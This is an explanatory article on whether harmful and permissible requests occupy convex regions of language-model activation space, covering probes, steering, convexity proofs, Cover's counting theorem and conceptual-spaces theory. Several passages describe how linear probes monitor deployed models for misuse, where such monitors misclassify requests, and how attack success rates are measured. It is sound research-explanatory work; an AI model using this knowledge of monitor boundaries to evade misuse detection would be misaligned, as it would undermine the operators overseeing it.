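# Are harmfulness and permissibility convex regions in language model representation space?

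## How a language model represents a request, and what the question asks

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to answer most requests and decline some, such as requests for help with a poisoning. Inside the model, each request becomes a set of long lists of numbers. Each list fixes a point in a space of many dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. Harmful and harmless requests tend to land in different regions of that space. Engineers already use this separation to detect misuse and to change what a model does, but the shape of the regions is much less settled than their existence. They may be convex, which means that the straight segment between any two points in a region stays inside it, as it does in a disc but not in a crescent.

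### From text to a point in space

A language model first splits a request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of open-weight models from Meta, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Their vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. At that rate, the 40-character request "How do I pick the lock on my front door?" is about ten tokens long.

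The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each vector has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers work on it in turn. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The second is a small neural network, usually called an MLP, that processes each token's vector separately. Each layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers.

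An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, and all the possible vectors there form the representation space of that layer and position. With ten tokens and 32 layers, the lock request is represented by 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers, rather than by a single vector. The largest Llama 3 model, with 126 layers and 16,384 entries per vector, produces far more.

Researchers have to choose one of these activations, or combine several, to represent a request. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the activation at "pick" contains no information about whose door it is. Researchers usually choose the last token because its activation can draw on the whole request. But chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's words to mark where the reply begins, so "last token" can mean the last token of the user's words or of the whole prompt.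 Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared the two in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. Activations at the end of the user's words grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse it. These groupings can differ because models sometimes refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

### Directions, probes and steering

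The simplest way to find harmfulness in representation space is the difference in means. Collect activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, always at the same layer and token position. Average each set, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to length one:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The unit vector r is a direction. The score of a new activation x is the dot product x · r, which is how far x lies along that direction.

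Suppose that, in two dimensions, the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones average (1, 1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages score 6.4 and 1.4, so a natural threshold is the halfway value, 3.9. A new prompt at (3, 3) scores 4.2 and falls on the harmful side. The points that score exactly 3.9 form a straight line. In 4,096 dimensions, the points at the threshold form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the space in two. Everything on one side of it is a half-space.

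A small number of prompts is enough. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, averaged 32 prompts per class. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used 100 per class and found that this method stopped improving at about 50. The choice of prompts matters more, because the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts are all about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, r will partly be a chemistry direction. To reduce this problem, *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) matches each harmful prompt to a harmless one with nearly the same topic and form. It also keeps only the pairs in which the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, so harm and refusal remain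 perfectly correlated in its data.

A linear probe is trained to find the same kind of boundary. It computes w · x + b, where the weights w and the offset b start out arbitrary, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of harm. Training then adjusts w and b to bring these numbers closer to the labels that people or other models have given the prompts. The difference in means uses only the two averages, but the probe can also account for how the points scatter around them.

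A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples almost perfectly without learning anything useful, so researchers test it on held-out data, meaning prompts that were not used to fit it. Llorente-Saguer used separate sets to fit the direction, choose the layer, and run the final evaluation, which included three collections of prompts not used in the first two steps. In the main collection, every harmful prompt ended with a full stop and most harmless ones did not, so a classifier using only the final punctuation mark separated the two almost perfectly. A held-out sample from the same collections would have had the same flaw, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before measuring anything.

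A harder test uses held-out prompts of a different kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and made every test set differ in some way from the training data. Probes trained only on short prompts did poorly on long ones, which suggests that a boundary that fits one sample of requests may misclassify requests in another.

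A probe reads activations and leaves them alone. Steering changes them while the model runs. Joad and colleagues give the two standard operations, for an activation x and a unit direction r:

- to add the concept, replace x with x + αr, where α sets the strength;
- to remove it, replace x with x − (x · r)r, which leaves x with no component along r.

The second operation projects x onto the hyperplane that passes through the origin at right angles to r, moving x to the nearest point on it. The appropriate strength α varies between models. Joad and colleagues chose 2.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 100 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

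A successful probe shows that a representation contains the information, but the later layers of the model may not use it. If steering along r changes the output, those layers do use something that lies along r. Zhao and colleagues asked a model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

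### How to read the figures

Studies of directions and probes report their results in a handful of measures, three of which need explaining.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5, such as the 0.37 of the worst probe in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), means the detector ranks the pair in the wrong order more than half the time.

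AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working detector uses a single threshold, which has to be strict. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 are wrongly flagged. Llorente-Saguer therefore also reports the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches when it flags only 1% of the harmless ones. The two measures can differ widely. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught 30% of harmful prompts at that setting. A high AUROC on its own is weak evidence that a boundary is in the right place, because the errors that matter most for the boundary's shape lie close to it.

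Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, which correspond to angles of roughly 66 to 53 degrees. These angles look wide, but two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a similarity of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance. A wide angle may also result from how the activations are read. Llorente-Saguer found harm directions about 73 degrees apart in the same layer of the same models when one was read at the last token and the other by taking the maximum of each entry over all the tokens.

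Attack success rate is the share of attacks that get harmful help from a model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) replayed a set of attacks against a model with 501 billion parameters and estimated that their monitor cut the rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the monitor raised an alert before the response ended. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic count a response as harmful if it meets at least half as many points on a grading list as an unprotected model's answer. A stricter or looser rule would give a different rate for the same attacks, so rates from different studies are seldom comparable.

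### A walk between two harmful requests

Now take two harmful requests that have little in common, say one for help with a poisoning and one for help with a fraud against pensioners. Record the activation of each at the same layer and token position, and call them a and b. The points on the straight line between them are

x(t) = (1 − t)a + tb

with t running from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5 the point is the plain average of the two. Is every point on the way still harmful to the model?

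Almost none of these points is the activation of a sentence anyone has typed, but researchers can still test them by overwriting the model's activation with x(t) and running the remaining layers. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this with ordinary text in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. One of their pairs was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They mixed the two last-token activations after the first layer in 50 evenly spaced proportions and measured how far the model's final activation moved. For pairs with different meanings, the final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again, as if the line crossed a single boundary between two regions. The jump was sharper in larger models, though the largest had only 7 billion parameters. None of the prompts was harmful,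 so the experiment shows that the method is feasible but not what lies between the poisoning and fraud requests.

The answer also depends on how the points between two requests are labelled as harmful or permissible. If a linear probe labels them, both regions are convex by definition, because the score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, and if both are above the threshold, so is the average. Convexity needs testing only when the labels come from another source, such as the model's own behaviour, a more flexible classifier, or where real requests fall in the space.

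Existing safeguards depend on the answer. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that now monitor Google's Gemini for misuse. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built screens all traffic with a linear probe and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of traffic. A linear probe that reads one activation treats harm as a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If harmful requests form two clumps with harmless ones in between, any such boundary will either miss a clump or flag the harmless requests in the middle. Alfano and colleagues use a small network with memory, whose boundary can curve.

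Interventions depend even more on the shape, because they move activations to places where no real request may ever have put them. A method that moves an activation to the nearest point of a "safe" region works as intended only if that region is where its designers drew it. Such interventions are no longer confined to laboratories. In June 2026 Anthropic listed steering vectors among the methods it would use to limit, without telling the user, what its model Claude Fable 5 did for people building rival frontier models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Two days after publication, Anthropic replaced that safeguard with a visible switch to another model, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026).

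There are four possible answers, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from open-weight models far smaller than the ones AI companies sell. The simplest is a single flat boundary with harmful requests on one side. Llorente-Saguer's work divides requests this way, using one direction, in twelve small models. The second is a convex region with a curved or many-sided edge. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) found that many kinds of concept form approximately convex regions in networks that process images, sound and text. The third is a set of scattered pieces. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) describes concepts whose examples lie in several clusters that no single hyperplane can separate from the rest. The fourth is that the boundary may have no fixed place. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically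 over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told a model that it was "opposite day", and within a few turns the answers to ethical questions had changed sides.

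## Convex, linearly separable, connected: three properties told apart

Convexity, connectedness and linear separability are easy to confuse. Convexity and connectedness are properties of a single region, while linear separability is a property of a pair of regions.

- A region S is convex if, for any two points x and y in S and any t between 0 and 1, the point tx + (1 − t)y is also in S.
- A region is connected if some path, however bent, runs between any two of its points without leaving it.
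- Two sets are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other side.

Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not overlap. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the points.

Every convex region is connected, because a straight segment is itself a path. Nothing else follows from anything else, so six of the eight combinations can occur, and all six fit in the plane:

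| Harmful and permissible requests in the plane | Harmful region convex | Harmful region connected | Linearly separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful disc beside a permissible disc | yes | yes | yes |
| A harmful disc inside a permissible ring | yes | yes | no |
| A harmful crescent above a line, permissible requests below | no | yes | yes |
| A harmful crescent with permissible requests in its hollow | no | yes | no |
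| Two harmful discs above a line, permissible requests below | no | no | yes |
| Two harmful discs with permissible requests between them | no | no | no |

### Decision regions and occupied regions

A classifier labels every point in representation space, including the vast majority that no request produces. The points it labels harmful form its harmful decision region. The occupied region is where the activations of real harmful requests fall, and it can have a very different shape.

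Suppose harmful requests lie along the curve y = x² for x between −2 and 2, and permissible requests lie below y = −1. The line y = −0.5 separates them. The half-plane above that line is convex, but the set of harmful requests is not. The midpoint between the curve's two ends, (−2, 4) and (2, 4), is (0, 4), where there are no requests. A linear probe with this boundary gives (0, 4) the same harm score as the ends, although nothing in the data supports that. The average of the harmful requests, which the difference in means uses, is also off the curve, at about (0, 1.3) if the requests are spread evenly in x.

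A perfect linear probe shows that the convex hulls of the two classes do not overlap. Harmful requests could still fill a convex region, a connected region that is not convex, or several disconnected regions on the same side of the boundary.

Tětková and colleagues draw a related distinction between an input's true class and the label a model assigns to it. They found that approximately convex regions are common, but they measured convexity for the model's labels. The inputs that truly belong to a class may form a different shape.

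### If both sides are convex, the boundary is flat

Convexity is a much stricter condition for decision regions than for occupied regions, because two decision regions together fill the whole space. If the harmful and permissible decision regions are both convex, the boundary between them has to be a single hyperplane.

The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem, which goes back to Hermann Minkowski. For any two non-empty, disjoint convex sets in a finite-dimensional space, there is a non-zero vector w and a number c such that w · x ≥ c for every x in one set and w · x ≤ c for every x in the other. Let H be the harmful region and P the permissible region, and suppose that H is the set where w · x ≥ c.

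1. Pick any point z with w · z > c. It has to be in H or in P, because the two regions fill the space.
2. It can't be in P, where no score exceeds c. So it is in H.
3. By the same reasoning, every point with a score below c is in P.
4. Only the points that score exactly c remain, and they form a hyperplane.

The converse also holds, because both sides of any linear threshold, such as a linear probe's, are convex. Saying that the harmful and permissible regions are both convex is therefore equivalent to saying that one linear threshold decides between them.

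Points exactly on the hyperplane may go to either side, or some to each. For example, in the plane, everything above the horizontal axis plus the right half of the axis is a convex set with a convex complement, but it is neither an open nor a closed half-plane. *Convex geometry over ordered hyperfields* (2023) uses the term hemispace for any convex set whose complement is also convex. For language models, where the boundary points go hardly matters, because an activation will almost never score exactly c.

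The argument depends on two labels covering the whole space. With a third label, such as "unclear", three convex wedges that meet at a point can divide the plane. The argument also fails for occupied regions, because they leave gaps. Two convex occupied regions that do not touch usually have many separating hyperplanes, and, as the banana shows, a separating hyperplane does not make either region convex.

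### Rules joined by "and" and rules joined by "or"

If the boundary is not flat, at most one side can be convex. Which side depends on how the conditions for harm combine.

The intersection of two convex regions A and B is convex. If x and y are in both regions, the segment between them stays in A because A is convex and in B because B is convex, so it stays in the intersection. The same reasoning works for any number of convex regions. The union of A and B may not be convex, because if x is only in A and y is only in B, part of the segment between them may lie outside both regions.

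Suppose one axis measures how much a request helps with poisoning, another measures how much it helps with fraud, and a request is harmful if either score exceeds 3. Permissible requests score at most 3 on both axes, so their region is an intersection of two half-planes, which is convex. The harmful region is a union of two half-planes and is not convex, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both harmful but their midpoint, (2, 2), is permissible.

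Every closed convex region is an intersection of half-spaces. The region is a polytope if finitely many half-spaces are enough to define it, and its boundary can be smooth if infinitely many are needed. For any point outside the region, exactly one point in the region is nearest, which is useful for methods that project activations onto it.

Each of the two decision regions may be convex or not, which gives four cases. They differ in whether the label can change along a straight line between two requests with the same label.

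| Convex decision regions | Typical shape | Walk between two harmful points | Walk between two permissible points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | One flat boundary | Stays harmful | Stays permissible |
| Permissible only | A permissible pocket with harm on several sides | Can cross permissible ground | Stays permissible |
| Harmful only | A harmful pocket with permissible ground on several sides | Stays harmful | Can cross harmful ground |
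| Neither | A wavy boundary, or scattered pieces of both | Can cross permissible ground | Can cross harmful ground |

The harmful region is not convex if the straight line from the poisoning request to the fraud request passes through any permissible point, but no finite number of lines that stay within the region can prove that it is convex.

Whether a region is convex can also depend on how people group the labels. A common kind of classifier computes one linear score per category and picks the highest, usually after converting the scores to probabilities with softmax. The *Supplementary Materials* to the paper by Tětková and colleagues prove that each category's region is convex for this kind of classifier, and for one that assigns each point to the nearest of several prototypes.

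Suppose a linear classifier picks the highest-scoring category and has one category for permissible requests and ten for kinds of harm. The permissible region is where the permissible score is higher than all ten others. This region is an intersection of ten half-spaces, so it is a convex polytope. The harmful region is a union of ten convex pieces and is usually not convex. With one category of harm and ten of harmless requests, the harmful region is convex and the permissible region usually isn't. With several categories of each, usually neither region is convex, even though each category's own region is.

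A measure from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, makes it possible to see such an asymmetry in a finite sample. It fixes a target set A and considers every half-space that contains all of A. Among these it finds the one with the fewest members of the other set, B:

s(A, B) = 1 − (fewest members of B in such a half-space) / (number of points in A)

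A value of 1 means that the sets are linearly separable. If 100 harmful requests form a ring around 100 permissible ones, any half-space that contains the whole ring also contains everything inside it, so the measure is 0 with the harmful requests as the target. With the permissible requests as the target, a half-space can contain all of them and still leave out part of the ring. If it leaves out 40 harmful requests, the measure is 0.4. An ordinary accuracy figure would not show which class surrounds the other.

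### Why the answer depends on the layer

Whether a region is convex may change from one layer of a model to the next. It does not change under an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector: f(x) = Ax + b. For any two points,

f(tx + (1 − t)y) = t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y),

so segments go to segments and convex regions to convex regions. Linear separability also survives if the map never sends two different points to the same place, as Wei and colleagues prove. Rotating, shifting or stretching the whole space makes no difference to either property.

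The layers of a language model are not affine, however. The MLP in each layer applies an affine map and then a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to each entry of the result. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a representation with a single number, two harmful requests might be at −2 and 2 and a permissible one at 0. No threshold separates the two kinds of request. An affine map from x to the pair (x, −x) puts the three points on a line in the plane, in the same order. ReLU then moves the harmful requests to (0, 2) and (2, 0) and leaves the permissible one at (0, 0). The line u + v = 1 now separates the harmful requests from the permissible one.

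ReLU can also destroy convexity and separability. It bends the convex segment from (−2, 2) to (2, −2) into a non-convex L that runs down one axis to the origin and out along the other. In a one-number representation, a harmful request at −1 and a permissible one at −2 both become 0, so no classifier can tell them apart. The loss is less severe in a transformer, because each layer adds its result to the vector it received.

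Wei and colleagues used the same pairing of a number with its negative to construct layers that are guaranteed to improve separability. They also tested ReLU and two smoother functions on artificial data whose measure started at 0.6, in 18,360 combinations of data, function, scale and shift. In 5,841 of these, they could certify an improvement from the positions of the points before the function was applied, even though the two sets remained inseparable afterwards. The effect of a nonlinear step depends on the positions of the points it is applied to, so it may improve separability in one layer but not in the next.

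A linear map turns the model's final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The set of final vectors that give a particular token the highest score is therefore convex. But refusals can begin with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", so the vectors that lead to a refusal form a union of such sets, which need not be convex even at the last layer. The vectors at an earlier layer that map into a convex set may themselves form a bent or disconnected set. Tětková and colleagues point out that networks with several layers can approximate any decision region, including a disconnected one. A claim that harmfulness is convex is incomplete without a layer and a token position.

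### Convexity on curved data

Straight segments may be the wrong test of convexity if real activations lie on a curved surface inside the larger space. A straight line between two activations can leave that surface, just as the straight line from Madrid to Tokyo runs underground. The shortest path that stays on the surface is called a geodesic.

A region of a surface is geodesically convex if, for any two of its points, at least one geodesic between them lies entirely in the region. The definition requires only one because two points can have several geodesics between them, such as the meridians between the Earth's poles.

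On the banana-shaped curve, a harmful region can be convex in the ordinary sense or the geodesic sense without being convex in the other. If every request lies on y = x² and those from x = −1 to x = 1 are harmful, the straight segment between the two ends of the harmful stretch leaves the curve, so the stretch is not convex in the ordinary sense. It is geodesically convex, because the path along the curve between any two harmful requests stays harmful. If instead requests are harmful where y is greater than 1 and permissible elsewhere, the harmful decision region is a half-plane, which is convex. But the only path along the curve from one arm to the other passes through the permissible requests at the bottom, so the harmful part of the curve is not geodesically convex.

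Geodesic convexity is also less stable from one representation to another. Stretching a space in one direction keeps straight lines straight but can change which route over a curved surface is shortest. Tětková and colleagues estimate geodesics with a graph of neighbouring data points, and prove that convexity measured this way is unaffected by changes that preserve all distances or scale them equally. This guarantee does not cover affine maps in general.

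Ordinary convexity is the relevant notion for steering, which moves an activation in a straight line, often off the data manifold. Geodesic convexity is closer to what happens when someone gradually rewords a request, because every intermediate version is a real request.

### How easily points separate in 4,096 dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, linear separability is cheap. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of dividing a set of points into two classes a hyperplane can reproduce. N points have 2^N possible labellings. If the points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane, the number of linearly separable labellings in d dimensions is

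L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the version for hyperplanes that can lie anywhere, which also appears in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013). For hyperplanes through the origin, the sum stops one term earlier.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the origin version by adding one point at a time, and the same steps work here. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a small shift of that hyperplane can then put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so there are L(N, d − 1) such labellings. Hence L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1),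 and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

In the plane, all 8 labellings of three points are separable, as are 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. In general, when N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2^N, so every labelling is separable.

For d = 4,096, the vector size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this holds for up to 4,097 points. Half of all labellings are still separable at 8,194 points, but only a few in a million are separable at 8,600.

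A probe fitted on 200 prompts is far below these limits. If the prompts' activations are in general position, some hyperplane will separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones without error, and the same would be true if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Perfect separation of the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the model represents harmfulness, let alone that harmful requests fill a half-space.

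The 200 prompts do not determine the label of a new one either. With 201 points every labelling is still separable, so some of the hyperplanes that fit the first 200 put the new prompt on the harmful side and others put it on the permissible side. By Cover's formula, about a third of new points would remain ambiguous even after 16,400 randomly labelled prompts. Probes fitted on a few hundred prompts often do work on new ones, probably because real classes tend to cluster and training tends to put the hyperplane midway between them. Cover's calculation includes neither tendency. Confirming that a particular probe works on new prompts requires testing it on held-out ones.

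Results on real activations roughly match the count. *RAPTOR* (2026), a study of linear probes, tested whether small training sets from six datasets, including one on hate speech, were linearly separable at each of 28 layers. A linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 combinations. The fitting procedure sometimes failed to converge, so some of the other 16 may have been separable too.

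General position is an idealisation, and where it fails, linear separability is more informative. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) identifies the number of dimensions the data span as the key quantity. If all activations lay in a flat 50-dimensional subspace, almost no random labelling of 200 prompts would be linearly separable, so separating the harm labels would be impressive. But points on a thin curve that winds through all 4,096 dimensions are as easy to separate as points in a cloud that fills the space.

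A more informative test is to find the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes can still be separated. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, the smallest dimension of a random subspace in which the two classes are still linearly separable. By Cover's count, 200 prompts with random labels need about 100 dimensions. If the harm labels needed only ten, the size of the space could not explain the separation, which would reflect how the model arranges the prompts.

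## Why concepts were expected to be convex: the theory of conceptual spaces

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, proposed in 1990 that concepts occupy convex regions. He built a theory of human concepts around this idea in two books, *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) and *The Geometry of Meaning* (2014). Tětková and colleagues later tested the idea in neural networks. Gärdenfors still defends convexity as a constraint on word meaning in *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language* (2024).

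Gärdenfors was trying to solve a puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had invented the word "grue" for things that are green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but only "green" gives a sensible prediction about the next one. Gärdenfors looked for the difference in geometry. In a space of colours with an added time axis, green things fill one unbroken region. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) explain in *Conceptual spaces* that the grue region is not convex, because it splits into a green part and a blue part at the date in the definition.

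### Dimensions, domains and regions

A conceptual space represents things as points and dissimilarity as distance. Its axes are quality dimensions, the ways things can differ, such as temperature, weight or brightness. Gärdenfors calls dimensions integral if people cannot perceive one without the other, as with the pitch and loudness of a tone, and separable if people can judge them independently. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. The standard example is colour, which consists of hue, saturation and brightness.

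Researchers usually build these spaces by asking people how similar various items are. A statistical technique called multidimensional scaling then places the items so that the distances between them match the answers. Douven and Gärdenfors (2020), in *What Are Natural Concepts?*, want the resulting space to have few dimensions, each of which people can interpret.

The convexity thesis takes one form for properties and another for concepts.

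- A natural property is a convex region of a single domain. Adjectives such as "red" and "sweet" typically express properties.
- A natural concept is a set of regions in several domains, together with the importance of each domain and the correlations between the regions. Nouns typically express concepts. "Apple" has regions for colour, shape, texture and taste.

The 2014 version of the theory requires each region in a noun's bundle to be convex. Apples could still form a non-convex set in the combined space, because correlations between the domains can rule out some combinations.

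The thesis applies only to natural concepts. For Douven and Gärdenfors, a concept is natural if it figures, or could plausibly figure, in human thinking. Convexity is necessary for a concept to be natural, so a non-convex region for "harmful" would count against the thesis only if "harmful" is a natural concept.

### Colours and vases

The best evidence comes from perception. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, call convexity a "remarkably regular property" of perceptual categories and give colour, taste and vowels as examples. The linguist Gerhard Jäger examined colour terms across the world's languages and found their regions convex, with negligible deviations. In a laboratory study, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths showed people examples of named colours and asked them to name other colours, then used their answers to teach the next group. After four rounds, the colour categories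 already showed clear signs of convexity.

Igor Douven ran a similar test on objects. He asked people which of a range of vessels were vases and which were bowls, and built a space of vessel shapes. For each person, he then drew the convex hull of the vessels they had called vases and checked whether it contained any vessels they had not called vases. It rarely did, and it never did when he used majority votes.

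The philosopher José Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2017) that evidence from the senses doesn't guarantee that other concepts are convex. Gärdenfors agrees, and writes in his reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* (2019), that a criterion guaranteed to hold everywhere "would have no empirical content". This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means the colour data offer little support for the claim that harmful requests form a convex region.

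### Prototypes and the distance rule

A more general argument starts from prototypes. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people regard some members of a category as more typical than others, for instance robins as more typical birds than chickens. Suppose that each category has a prototype, a point that stands for its most typical member, and that people put a new item x in the category whose prototype is nearest. The resulting regions are called Voronoi cells. The item is at least as close to prototype p as to a rival q when

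‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − q‖².

Both sides contain ‖x‖², which cancels and leaves

2(q − p) · x ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

This inequality defines a half-space. The cell of p is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each other prototype, so it is a convex polytope. With only two prototypes, the boundary is flat and lies halfway between them. A difference-in-means classifier with its threshold halfway between the two means applies this rule, with the average harmful and average harmless activations as prototypes.

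The derivation needs several premises, and each can fail. Some categories have no prototype. For example, no length is the most typical "long", although the lengths that count as long form a convex region. Gärdenfors uses such cases to show that his thesis does not depend on Voronoi cells. A category may also have several prototypes, such as one for poisonings and one for frauds. Its region is then a union of cells, which need not be convex.

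Hernández-Conde argues that prototypes support only the weaker claim that concepts are star-shaped. A region is star-shaped if it has a centre from which the straight line to any other point in the region stays inside. Suppose p is the prototype nearest to x. Moving from x straight towards p reduces the distance to p by the full length of the move, and by the triangle inequality it cannot reduce the distance to any other prototype by more. No other prototype therefore becomes closer than p, and the whole line from x to p stays in p's region. This argument does not cover the line between two arbitrary members, which convexity requires. Gärdenfors concedes that a prototype theorist should expect only star-shaped regions, and presents convexity as a stronger hypothesis for experiments to test.

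Convexity also depends on how people measure distance. A common family of distances is

d(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/m),

where m = 2 gives ordinary Euclidean distance and m = 1 gives city-block distance, the length of a walk along a grid of streets. The star-shape proof works for every m from 1 upwards, but the cancellation of ‖x‖² works only for m = 2. With city-block distance and prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 1), the points (1.4, −1) and (0.4, 3) are both closer to the first prototype. Their midpoint, (0.9, 1), is closer to the second. Psychologists usually find that Euclidean distance suits integral dimensions and city-block distance suits separable ones, but the fit is imperfect. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment on integral dimensions in which the best value was m = 1.7, and shows that cells bend at that value too. Gärdenfors replies that it remains an empirical question whether concepts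 in such spaces are in fact non-convex.

Even Euclidean cells can have curved boundaries if some prototypes count for more than others. Hernández-Conde imagines someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but very few foxes, and is therefore more likely to call an ambiguous animal a dog. He suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples the person has seen. If the person has seen only one fox, the distance to the fox prototype doubles, while the distance to the dog prototype hardly changes.

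Other ways to favour dogs have different effects. Suppose the fox prototype is at (0, 0) and the dog prototype is at (3, 0).

| Rule | Boundary | Fox region | Dog region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare plain distances | The line x = 1.5 | Convex | Convex |
| Subtract 3 from the squared distance to the dog prototype | The line x = 1 | Convex | Convex |
| Subtract 1 from the plain distance to the dog prototype | A hyperbola branch through (1, 0), bending round the fox prototype | Convex | Not convex |
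| Double the plain distance to the fox prototype | A circle of radius 2 centred on (−1, 0) | Convex | Not convex |

If we subtract a weight from the squared distance, the squared terms still cancel, so the boundary moves but stays flat. Every linear classifier that computes one score per category is equivalent to a rule of this kind. Subtracting the weight from the plain distance instead bends the boundary. Under that rule, the points (0.5, 4) and (0.5, −4) are both dogs but their midpoint, (0.5, 0), is a fox, so the dog region is not convex.

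Doubling the distance to the fox prototype disrupts convexity more. An animal at (−4, 0) is 4 from the fox prototype and 7 from the dog prototype, but it counts as a dog because the 4 is doubled to 8. The line from that animal to the dog prototype passes through the fox region, so the dog region is not even star-shaped around its own prototype. A weight of only 1.15 on one prototype is enough to make neighbouring regions non-convex in Hernández-Conde's own example, which has four prototypes.

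Gärdenfors accepts the geometry but knows of no psychological data that support sorting by multiplied distances. Neither he nor Hernández-Conde settles which rule people use, and a trained network may use a different one. If Hernández-Conde's rule described a model trained on few harmful requests and many permissible ones, harmful requests would occupy a bounded region surrounded by the permissible region.

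### Learning and agreement

Gärdenfors also argues that convex regions are easy to learn. A learner can average the examples of each category to get its prototype, remember only the prototypes, and work out the boundaries when needed. A few examples are enough, and a new one moves only the boundaries of its own category. But learning is easy here because the learner stores only prototypes. As Hernández-Conde points out, it is just as easy if the distance rule produces non-convex regions, so ease of learning is not a separate reason to expect convex ones.

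A 1986 experiment by Flannagan and colleagues gives more direct evidence that people prefer categories without gaps. They taught people a category in which extreme values were common and middle values rare. People found it hard to learn, and even those who learned it tended to accept the middle values and doubt the extreme ones. This supports the idea that learners are biased toward convex categories, but it doesn't show that categories are convex.

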